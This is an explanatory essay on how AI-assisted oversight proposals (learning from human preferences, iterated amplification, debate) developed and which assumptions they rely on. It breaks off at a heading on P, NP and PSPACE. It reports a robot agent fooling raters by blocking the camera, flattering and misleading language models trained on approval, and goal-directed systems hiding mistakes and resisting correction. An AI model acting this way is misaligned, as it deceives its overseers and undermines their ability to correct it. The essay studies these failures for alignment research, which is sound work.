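# From iterated amplification to superalignment: how proposals for AI-assisted oversight developed, and which assumptions they kept

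## The supervision problem and seven assumptions to follow

AI-assisted oversight means using AI systems to help people judge or train other AI systems whose work they could not judge alone. Much of the literature calls it scalable oversight. It is part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed four versions. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of the model being trained. In debate, two systems argue before a human judge. Recursive reward modeling uses the systems from one round to help people evaluate the next. The Superalignment plan was to build an AI system that would do alignment research itself. All four respond to the same difficulty, which comes from how machine learning works.

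### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, not from rules written line by line. Training compares the model's outputs with a standard and adjusts the model so that its next outputs fit the standard a little better. In supervised learning, the standard is a set of correct answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward, a number the model receives for its actions and learns to increase. Either way, a person or process has to supply the answers or rewards, and training pushes the model towards whatever that person or process measures.

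*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by where this signal can come from. For some tasks an algorithm can supply it, for example by applying the rules of Go to determine who won. For others a person can supply it, by labelling an image or judging whether a car drives "well". Neither source works for a third group, which includes setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot do these tasks or take in enough of the work to judge how an AI system is doing.

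Their example is a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Developers could train an AI system to imitate human planners' verdicts, but those verdicts may be far from the best available. They could instead train it on records of how transit systems fared over the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. The usual solution is a proxy, a quick measurement that tends to correlate with the desired outcome. The known hazard is that a proxy can become misleading when a system maximizes it. For example, user-reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit to society fairly well until a system starts to maximize it, when the system may do best by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

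People can demonstrate some tasks, and there are others they can't perform but can recognize when done well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the first kind to problems a computer can solve quickly (P) and the second to problems whose solutions it can check quickly (NP). In still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice.

### Learning from human preferences

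By 2018 there was a working method for tasks that people cannot demonstrate but can recognize when done well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had shown that a modest number of human choices could train a system without anyone writing a reward for it. Two of its contributors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, later wrote the amplification and debate papers, with one other colleague on each paper. A third, Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, was first author on the recursive reward modeling paper and later helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team.

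The method runs as a loop. A software agent acts in a simulated world, randomly at first. The program cuts the agent's behaviour into clips one to two seconds long and shows a person two of them. The person picks the clip closer to the goal, calls them equal, or says they cannot be compared. The researchers chose comparisons over scores because they found that people can compare clips consistently much more easily than they can score them consistently.

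The choices then go to a second neural network, the reward model. It assigns a reward to every moment of a clip, and the sum over the clip is the clip's total, R. The totals yield a prediction of what the person will choose:

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50 percent, and a lead of one unit raises a clip's probability to about 73 percent. Elo ratings in chess similarly translate a difference in points into a chance of winning. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The team also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better.

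In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the agent to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. The three processes run at the same time. New behaviour supplies new clips, new choices correct the reward model, and the corrected model provides the reward for further training. To make good use of human time, the program keeps several reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the choices, and shows people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

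The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, trained with about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. In that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand and got a less elegant flip. They made the backflip comparisons themselves, so the result is not evidence about ordinary raters. For most of the other experiments they hired contractors, who received one or two sentences of instruction per task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level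 with human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are hard to judge.

The method is practical because a reward model stands in for the person nearly all the time. People saw less than 1 percent of what the agents did. But the reward model is reliable only for behaviour close to what it has learned from. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly.

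The method later became standard for language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nine years after the backflip, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) called it the foundational technique of the current era, used at all the leading laboratories, though it acknowledged that each one's exact methods are hard to determine.

### When the judge cannot see the flaw

A failure in one of the 2017 experiments shows the problem that most of the later proposals address. An agent was being trained to grasp an object with a robot hand while raters watched through a single camera. It learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Training rewarded the raters' approval, and appearing to grasp the object won approval as well as grasping it did, so the agent learned to deceive the raters without anyone designing it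 to. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters judge depth. The fix was easy because the researchers could see what the raters were missing. When the task is to evaluate a transit plan or a long computer program, there may be nobody who can see what the raters miss.

Language models show milder forms of the same thing. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research which found that human raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, and that models trained on their preferences become more agreeable, sometimes at the expense of truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

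The most direct attempt to measure the effect is in dispute. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program to judge whether the output was correct. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. People also accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 points on the stories and 18.3 on the programs. A later critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of this to faults in the setup. The training code had cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model was never given the story. The critics re-ran one setting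 with both faults fixed and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the trials with people.

The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems optimized on user feedback. But the effect sizes from 2024 are a poor measure of ordinary training because the setup was faulty. The setup is still instructive, because a reward model without the story is in much the same position as a rater who cannot follow the work. When the critics reintroduced the cuts in their improved version, the model learned little beyond guessing.

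### "Scalable oversight" and its two meanings

The phrase "scalable oversight" is older than the four proposals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, used it for one of five research problems, although the abstract uses "scalable supervision". The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. Asking the staff about every object would settle each case, but nobody has time for that. The designers want to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but training has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

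In this first sense, the user can judge the agent's attempts but lacks the time to judge them all. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested ways to make do with less of the user's time. An agent might see its reward in only a fraction of its attempts and learn from the rest without it, or a model might learn to predict the reward, as one did a year later with the backflip.

The phrase "scalable oversight" gradually came to include cases where a rater would miss the flaw even with more time. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), the issue with very advanced systems is no longer data efficiency or human effort but safety, because people can no longer tell whether the system acts in their interest. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may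 outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Some readers find this definition too broad. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists arguments for and against such research that it labels dubious, including the complaint that the term amounts to "how do we get superhuman AIs to do what we want".

The older meaning is still in use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the two problems separately, because even if people with AI assistance can decide whether a given action is acceptable, doing so for every action will cost too much. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI-written work to overwhelm human reviewers long before that work exceeds what experts can understand. The four proposals mainly address the second problem, work that people cannot judge unaided,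 but each also has to keep its demands on human time reasonable.

### Seven assumptions

Each proposal relies on several claims about people, AI systems or training. Some are stated outright, and others have to be inferred from how the method is supposed to work.

The *decomposition assumption* is that people can split hard tasks into easier parts and combine the answers into a better answer. For example, a couple buying a house ask a surveyor about the roof, a lawyer about the title and a bank about the loan, and then decide whether to buy. According to the amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues, the improvement can be small. If ten copies of a model working together do 10 percent better than one, that is a usable training signal.

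The *evaluation assumption* is that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. A diner who cannot cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) claims this for "many tasks". It makes an exception for yes-or-no questions, because the answer alone gives the user little to evaluate, but argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

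Debate also needs the *honesty assumption*, which is that in an argument before a human judge, refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. For example, if a boy falsely tells his father that he has finished his homework, his sister can expose the lie by suggesting that their father check the notebook. Irving and colleagues call this assumption their central claim and leave it to experiments to determine where it holds.

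Every one of these methods relies on a person's judgement. The *judge assumption* is that this judgement, once assisted, is competent and well-intentioned enough to serve as the standard. For example, when a doctor explains two treatments to the parent of a sick child, the parent will choose well only if they understand the explanation and want what is best for the child.

Methods that work in rounds, with each system helping to train its successor, also need the *preservation assumption*. This is the assumption that if the helper in one round is aligned, the system trained with its help is aligned too, and that errors do not build up over the rounds. The worry is that small errors could accumulate until a system is misaligned but still looks aligned.

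The *training assumption* is that a model trained on a good signal will do what the signal rewards, even in new situations. This could fail in the same way that a learner who drives faultlessly beside her instructor on familiar streets might still drive badly on her first icy night alone.

The last is the *competitiveness assumption* that the safe method is cheap enough and performs well enough for developers to use it. Leike and colleagues required that aligned systems cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. The preference experiments of 2017 were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the experiment on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, $36 in human labour.

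## Iterated amplification, from Christiano's early posts to the October 2018 paper

Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification in blog posts from 2014, and in October 2018 he and two colleagues published a first experimental test. In this method, a person answers questions with the help of copies of the AI system being trained, and the system learns to give those answers directly. As the system improves, its copies become more helpful, and the person can take on harder questions.

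### Approval instead of goals

Most writing on AI safety in 2014 was about goal-directed machines, which have an objective and choose whatever actions serve it best. If the objective is slightly wrong, hiding the mistake and resisting correction would help the machine achieve it. In December 2014 Christiano suggested an alternative, the approval-directed agent. In his example, an AI system called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

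In chess, a goal-directed Arthur would make the moves most likely to win, while an approval-directed Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good. If Hugh is a weak player, Arthur will play weakly too. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do a careless job, which Hugh can notice and correct. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's design, including a switch to a better overseer.

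Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how bad a mistake would be, not only which action is best. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing under his car, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has a 99 percent chance of getting a 1, so Arthur will drive across.

If a more capable Arthur, the agent, searches through enough possible actions, he will find some that Hugh, the overseer, rates highly by mistake. Hugh therefore needs to be at least a little smarter than the process that comes up with the actions, but he won't stay smarter for long if only Arthur keeps improving. Christiano suggested starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and making both more capable together. Amplification became his way of doing this.

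### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016 Christiano described an ideal that such an overseer might approach. In his description, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He credited the idea of a self-containing acronym to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who later became one of the proposal's most detailed critics.

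For example, suppose a mayor asks Hugh whether the town should build a new hospital. Hugh asks the machine what the building would cost. The machine answers as Hugh would if he studied only the cost and had his own machine to ask about land prices and wages. This second Hugh gets land prices from a third Hugh, who has studied only land. The Hughs form an imaginary tree, in which each works on a small piece of the problem and passes an answer up to the one who asked.

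Nobody can build this tree, because it is infinitely deep and requires perfect imitation, so Christiano also defined versions that use a real learning algorithm. In one, the algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the same algorithm. In another, it searches for the output that a person would rate most highly after consulting the algorithm. Neither version can be more capable than the learning algorithm inside it. Christiano guessed that the version trained on ratings could probably match that algorithm's full ability and that the imitation version probably could not. He considered HCH the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

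### Making a weak system stronger

In October 2016, Christiano made the step from one level of the tree to the next a research problem in its own right and named it capability amplification. The task is to use a system A, many times if necessary, to get better results than A gives alone. He wrote the improved system as A⁺.

His example is a question-answering system, A, that can give the solubility of table salt and of table sugar but cannot combine the two figures to answer which dissolves better in water. A person can still find out by asking A simpler questions. The person first asks how to measure solubility, and A answers that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks about each substance separately, gets 360 grams per litre for salt and 2 kilograms per litre for sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

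Amplification can be repeated. In the first round, there is no AI system, and a person works with whatever tools are available. Each later round gives the person access to a system as good as the result of the previous round. Under some simple conditions, the sequence converges to a limit very similar to HCH. The improved system may be very slow. Christiano imagined spending a whole day to improve on a system that answers in one second.

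Christiano also looked for tasks that no amount of amplification could accomplish. One was writing a good textbook on general relativity using people who each work for a single day and have never studied calculus. A day may be too short for any of them to understand the theory, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write correct sentences together. Christiano called this a hard problem. Human values could be another obstacle, since working out what someone wants may take more than a day. He thought this was less serious because even an AI system with a crude grasp of values could understand that people want to stay in control and don't want anything terrible to happen.

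At the time, Christiano considered capability amplification less tractable than his other research problems and thought it unlikely to suit machine-learning researchers. A year later he had changed his mind, partly because of a program that played Go.

### The likeness to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) explains that the program learns two functions, one that quickly predicts which moves are promising and one that estimates who is winning. To choose a move, it uses both to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations. The first function is then trained to predict the result of this slower search without running it. As its predictions improve, the search finds better moves, which become the next training target. Researchers call this general method expert iteration.

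Iterated amplification uses the same loop, but in place of the search, the expert is a person who breaks up a question, puts the parts to copies of the model and combines the answers. Distillation then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. Christiano now called finding ways to amplify a system without losing its alignment "a tractable problem today", and thought researchers could get experimental feedback on it from existing machine learning.

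Unlike amplification, AlphaGo Zero always has an outside fact to learn from, because the rules of Go determine a winner even if both sides move at random. In amplification, what counts as a good answer depends only on how the person splits questions and combines answers. In the discussion under the 2017 post, readers noted that this difference makes AlphaGo Zero better grounded and more likely to train stably, a worry that partly motivated the 2018 experiments. Others thought distillation was the hardest part, because ordinary training does not guarantee that the faster model is as safe as the process it copies.

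Amplification is the older idea, but *AI safety via debate* appeared in May 2018, five months before the amplification paper. Irving and colleagues called the two approaches closely related. Debate keeps amplification's central method of breaking a question that is too hard for the judge into smaller ones.

### How the algorithm works

In the amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues, Amplify^H(X) stands for a human expert H and an AI agent X working together. To answer a question, H asks X a fixed number of helpful subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then gives a final answer. X is then trained to produce that final answer on its own.

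OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates this with network security. Someone defending a collection of servers and routers can ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Each of these questions breaks into smaller ones, down to whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes both that tasks can be broken down this way and that people can do the smallest pieces themselves.

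At the start, X answers at random and is no help. H can still answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, X learns those answers too, and so on. Throughout, H with several copies of X answers a little better than X alone, and X learns from that difference.

Asking a person to split every training question would take far too long. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H', to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. Four processes run at the same time:

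1. The program draws a question, H answers it with the help of X, and the program records every subquestion, every reply from X and the final answer.
2. H' trains on these records, learning to predict each of H's decisions.
3. The program draws many more questions, answers them with H' in place of H, and stores the results.
4. X trains on the stored questions and answers.

H has to keep contributing throughout. X's replies change as it learns, so H' needs fresh examples of how H responds to them.

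The method can also handle material too large for H to read. If the question concerns the risks in a hundred-page design document, H can ask about the document without having read all of it, and look at small parts when needed. In the experiments, X read each body of material once and reused that work for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

The finished agent, X, answers questions directly instead of splitting them, and its method may be very different from the one the person, H, used. Christiano and colleagues saw this as a strength, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it whole. It also means that people can't learn how X arrives at its answers by checking how H splits questions.

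### Thirteen passes, worked by hand

The simplest task in the paper concerns permutations. A permutation of eight people can be thought of as a rule for passing parcels. Each person always passes to the same colleague, and no two people pass to the same one. Suppose the parcel travels in this order before returning to person 1:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

If person 1 starts with the parcel, who has it after 13 passes? H can look up any single pass correctly. For more than one pass, H relies on X and splits the number of passes into two equal halves, plus one extra pass if the number is odd, so 13 becomes 6, 6 and 1.

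H first asks X where a parcel from person 1 ends up after six passes, and X answers 3. H then asks where a parcel from person 3 ends up after six passes, and X answers 8. Finally, H looks up person 8, who passes to person 5. The answer is 5, and X trains on the pair "13 passes from person 1" and "5".

This works only if X can already handle six passes. It learned those the same way, by splitting six passes into three and three. Three passes from person 1 lead to person 2, and three more lead to person 3. H can answer the three-pass questions without X, using three look-ups. So X first learns to answer questions about two or three passes, then four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and each further level roughly doubles the number of passes it can handle.

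If H carried out the whole split by hand, H would need 13 separate look-ups, no fewer than by following the parcel from person to person. Training saves H work because X learns, at each level, to answer a whole class of questions in one step, so H never has to go down more than one level.

Mistakes at one level affect the next. If X answers six-pass questions correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, H will get both halves right only about 90 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw this in training, where H' and X together were slightly less accurate on each level than X was on the level below, and X, which was learning to copy them, was less accurate still. But the errors did not grow out of control. As X became reliable on short journeys, the answers it was trained on for longer ones became reliable too.

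### The experiment

The paper reports tests on five tasks of this kind. In each, X receives a body of facts and answers questions about it. The researchers replaced the person with a short hand-written program that always splits questions the same way.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Splitting queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k steps? | Two halves, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
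| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by earlier variables? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all binary strings matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
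| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first point on the way, ask how far it is from there, and add one | 24,000 |

The shortest-path program shows how the split can also correct X, so that a poor suggestion need not become the next training answer. To find the first point on the path, the program compares X's suggestion with another candidate, which may be a random neighbour. It keeps the one that X estimates is closer to the target. If X suggests a point that is not a neighbour, the program gives no distance.

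For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on correct answers. The model trained by iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than this baseline. Iterated amplification needed about twice the computation per question, because the program generates each answer by running H' and X between 3 and 10 times. Generating the answers on a separate machine kept the total training time the same. Both methods began with small problems and moved on to larger ones.

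Amplification's main advantage was that it required far less from the expert. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. X still trained on a vast number of answers, but the program generated them. Christiano and colleagues expect this advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, since splitting a question with help is easier than answering it without help. They also expect realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, because a model that imitates a person's choices would have to understand language well.

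The result shows that the loop can reach correct answers without an outside score. That answered the worry about stability for these five tasks, but the conditions favoured the method because every question had an exact answer, every split was correct, and every look-up returned the truth.

The researchers acknowledged that the main limit was their use of a program to split up the tasks. The experiment therefore did not test whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the untidy ways in which they would do it. OpenAI said it had not yet used human trainers because they would introduce complications, but it planned to, and trials with people followed later.

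They named other simplifications. They chose tasks that a computer can already solve so that they could check the results, whereas the method is for tasks whose results nobody can check. They started with a set of questions that already covered every subquestion the program would ask. In a real application, the designer would have to construct such a set, and X would get no training on any subquestions left out. Finally, X learned by copying answers. For many important uses, the researchers expected to train a reward model on the judgements of H and X together and then have X maximize the reward. The experiment did not test that version, which is closer to the approval-directed agent of 2014.

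Christiano and colleagues argued from organizations rather than from evidence about people. They reasoned that groups often do much better than individuals, and that copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies can work one after another if the job does not divide into parallel parts, and they have no office politics or conflicting interests to manage. For the transit system, a person could have copies compare the two designs on usefulness and cost and look for risks in each. The copies would break costs down into construction, maintenance and disruption, and then break those down further. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks the city should accept. X is supposed to learn these from how the person weighs the answers.

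The argument makes it plausible that some tasks divide well, but it is less informative about tasks like the relativity textbook, where the difficulty is a concept that no single worker understands.

### Why the result was supposed to be safe

An agent can learn quickly and still be dangerous, so safety needs a separate argument, which is meant to support the preservation assumption. Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. If the user wants a blue wall, an aligned assistant may choose a slightly wrong blue, but it will not paint the wall perfectly while secretly doing something the user would hate.

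Suppose the first agent closely imitates a trustworthy person. A team of that person and several such agents should also be trustworthy, and more capable than the person alone. If the next agent faithfully learns to do what this team does, it will also be trustworthy, and it can help in the following round. For this to work, both the teamwork and the training have to preserve alignment in every round.

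Christiano invited criticism of this argument in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique, later published with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticizing a misunderstanding of the proposal, because he could not find one version that answered all his objections.

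### Can a team be worse than its members?

Yudkowsky's opening objection was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He compared such a system to John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. That person can't use the replies to order the dish they want, because they don't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, thousands of kind people might each process a message without knowing what the whole organization is doing, so their kindness would not affect its plans.

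His test case was an advanced method for training neural networks, which nobody could design without understanding calculus. He imagined workers who each work for only one day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus. If together they invented the method, he argued, they would be carrying out the steps of a larger intelligence that none of them understood, and they could not tell whether it was using the method for good or evil. If it worked to win their approval, it might also learn to manipulate them.

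Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out a harmful search for solutions, but he denied that his argument was simply that good parts make a good whole. He believed that misalignment comes from particular pressures in the way a system searches for good results. He therefore planned to start with weak agents that are free of such pressures and combine them only in ways that do not create new ones. He thought his remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether people can divide up difficult thinking in this way, and he hoped to settle it with simple tasks on which the two expected different results.

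Yudkowsky was right that good workers do not guarantee a good system, and Christiano did not dispute this. Neither showed whether good workers could do advanced research while each understood enough to keep the whole system working as intended. Yudkowsky's example is similar to the relativity textbook example that Christiano had found hard in 2016. The October experiment could not help answer this open question, because the program that split up its problems had no values to lose and its tasks left no room for a hidden purpose.

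### How exact does the imitation have to be?

Yudkowsky was excited by the plan's use of exact imitation, which would prevent hidden extra behaviour because an exact copy of a person has only the properties of the original. Training that rewards only results doesn't offer this protection. For example, a person can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but can't easily check that it does nothing else, such as sending hidden radio signals from the computer's memory. Rewarding the program only for solved cubes does nothing to prevent those signals.

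He doubted that anyone could achieve exact imitation. Copying a Go master's style so well that a scholar could not tell the difference is harder than beating the master. An AI system that imitated a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities and more, and developers would have to trust such a powerful system before they had a way to make it safe.

Approximate imitation brought back the original problem. An agent that behaves exactly like Christiano but is slightly less clever would probably be safe, but one that merely passes as human might have any flaw that people can't detect. Small departures from the original could also grow, because each round of amplification makes imperfect copies of a team of imperfect copies.

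Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to supervise each new agent and inspect its reasoning as well as its answers. He also wanted techniques for finding situations in which an agent might behave badly, or for proving that there were none. Inaccurate copies would then still make many mistakes, but they would not become hostile. He considered both problems hard and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible to solve, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

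After this exchange, the safety of amplification depended on solving two other research problems, and no longer on copying people well. The October experiment addressed neither problem. Yudkowsky had shown that the proposal was incomplete, but not that it was impossible to complete.

Later language models weakened one part of Yudkowsky's case, because useful imitation proved easier than he had expected. He had called it "a pretty huge ask" to imitate people well enough to preserve their intelligence and good character. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could recognize many consequences that people care about, such as that a plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a fire would destroy her music collection. People sympathetic to Yudkowsky accepted this example but doubted that such models could do the hardest engineering without becoming dangerous. They still disagreed with Christiano's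 side about whether that work can be divided into safe pieces. Models that imitate human writing also imitate its inconsistencies, such as condemning lying and then lying, so their success at imitation does not show that a large team of them would stay honest.

### What would safety cost?

Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version of the plan in which a million different predictors would check one another, so that at least one was likely to be honest. He took this to mean that the system would be a million times slower than its rivals. He thought a safety-minded project could tolerate a slowdown closer to about 20 times.

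Christiano agreed that a factor of a million was hopeless and thought that even a factor of ten was almost certain to fail. The large group of predictors had been only one possible technique, and he had since become pessimistic about it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary he endorsed, gives the aim as assistants that are "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

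The twofold overhead in the October experiment is within Christiano's limit, but it covers only generating training answers. It leaves out inspecting each agent's reasoning and searching for rare bad behaviour, which he had told Yudkowsky safety would depend on. Opinions about the full overhead varied widely. In the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader quoted Christiano's personal guess from 2017 that the chance of the strategy eventually producing benign, state-of-the-art agents was "perhaps as high as 50%". The same reader guessed that a developer had only a 5 percent chance of being able to build such a system in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 60 percent chance of being able to do it in at most a hundred times as long.

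### The assumptions amplification introduced

Iterated amplification introduced the decomposition and preservation assumptions and made the competitiveness assumption an explicit requirement. It kept the training assumption from learning from human preferences, along with the judge assumption, which now applied to a person who coordinates AI helpers. The form tested in 2018 dropped the evaluation assumption because H composes answers instead of grading them, but the assumption returned in the later version trained on rewards.

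## AI safety via debate, May 2018

Amplification works only if a person can think of useful questions to ask the AI system. In May 2018 Christiano, Amodei and their OpenAI colleague Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, which doesn't require this. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a person, who decides which one won. The researchers had come across the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

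### The rules

In the simplest version of the game, Irving and colleagues call the two debaters Alice and Bob. It has five rules:

1. Alice and Bob both see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

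The judge also needs an instruction about what counts as winning, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." For example, if the question is whether to interview a job applicant, the debaters would also see the applicant's résumé and past work.

The debaters learn by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. A single model can play both sides, which keeps them equally strong. If Alice were much stronger, she might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Once training is over, users can stop after the second rule and take the model's answer, because the debates are meant to provide a training signal. A reward model can learn to predict people's verdicts, as it did for the backflip, and judge most debates for them. Irving and colleagues thought this model could be weaker than the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

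Some questions come with more material than a person can examine, such as an image of ten billion pixels. The debaters can then show the judge small parts of it, but those parts have to be genuine. Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers the coin. Long answers can also be shown in part. If Bob's answer is a harmful 100-page document, Alice can warn the judge about it while most of the pages stay hidden.

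In this game, unlike in a debating contest, nobody assigns the sides, so both debaters can argue for the truth. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered.

### Why lying should be harder

The method depends on the assumption that in this game, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A lying debater has to keep each new statement consistent with both the lie and the facts that the judge can check, while the honest debater needs to find only one inconsistency.

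In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described a debate between two people who knew quantum computing, before a judge who did not. The question was whether quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A debater who gives a false definition loses at once, because the opponent can send the judge to Wikipedia. A liar therefore has to stay close to the truth and be vague. The honest debater can then demand an algorithm, which the liar has to make up. The two can go through its details until they disagree about a piece of algebra simple enough for the judge to check.

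If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope for three more things, none of which follows automatically from it. They expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. They hope that ordinary training methods can find something close to such an equilibrium and stay there. They also hope that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

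### Alaska or Bali

Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. If an AI system answers "Alaska", the person cannot tell whether there is a better choice. In a debate between two AI systems, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.

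The judge might have felt sure that Bob was right after his first answer, having forgotten about the passport. After Alice's objection, the judge might have felt sure that Bob was wrong, not knowing about the expedited service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels certain, until one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

The four statements leave out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. If each debater could choose from ten statements at every turn, the possible four-statement debates would form a tree with 10,000 paths. The full reason for preferring one destination is spread over the whole tree, but the judge reads only one path through it.

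One path can be enough because each debater chooses, from all the available statements, the ones most likely to win. If Bob had a stronger reply than the passport service, he would have used it, so when that reply fails, the judge can assume that his others would have failed too. If Alice opens with a poor destination, Bob will name a better one and win. If the judge can compare any two destinations correctly, two statements would be enough, since Alice can win only by naming the best destination at the start.

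This also explains why a debater who changes her answer loses, a rule that would be odd in a conversation between people. If Alice responds to "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she has admitted that she could not defend Alaska. If she could switch without losing, she could keep moving to new branches, and a single path through the tree would no longer be evidence about the rest of it.

The inference depends on strong players, and the players in the example fall short of ideal play. A strong Alice would have foreseen the passport service and opened differently. Similarly, in Go, an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end, which is good evidence of which player is better. But the amateur would learn little about the best opening move from a game between two beginners.

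### P, NP and PSPACE

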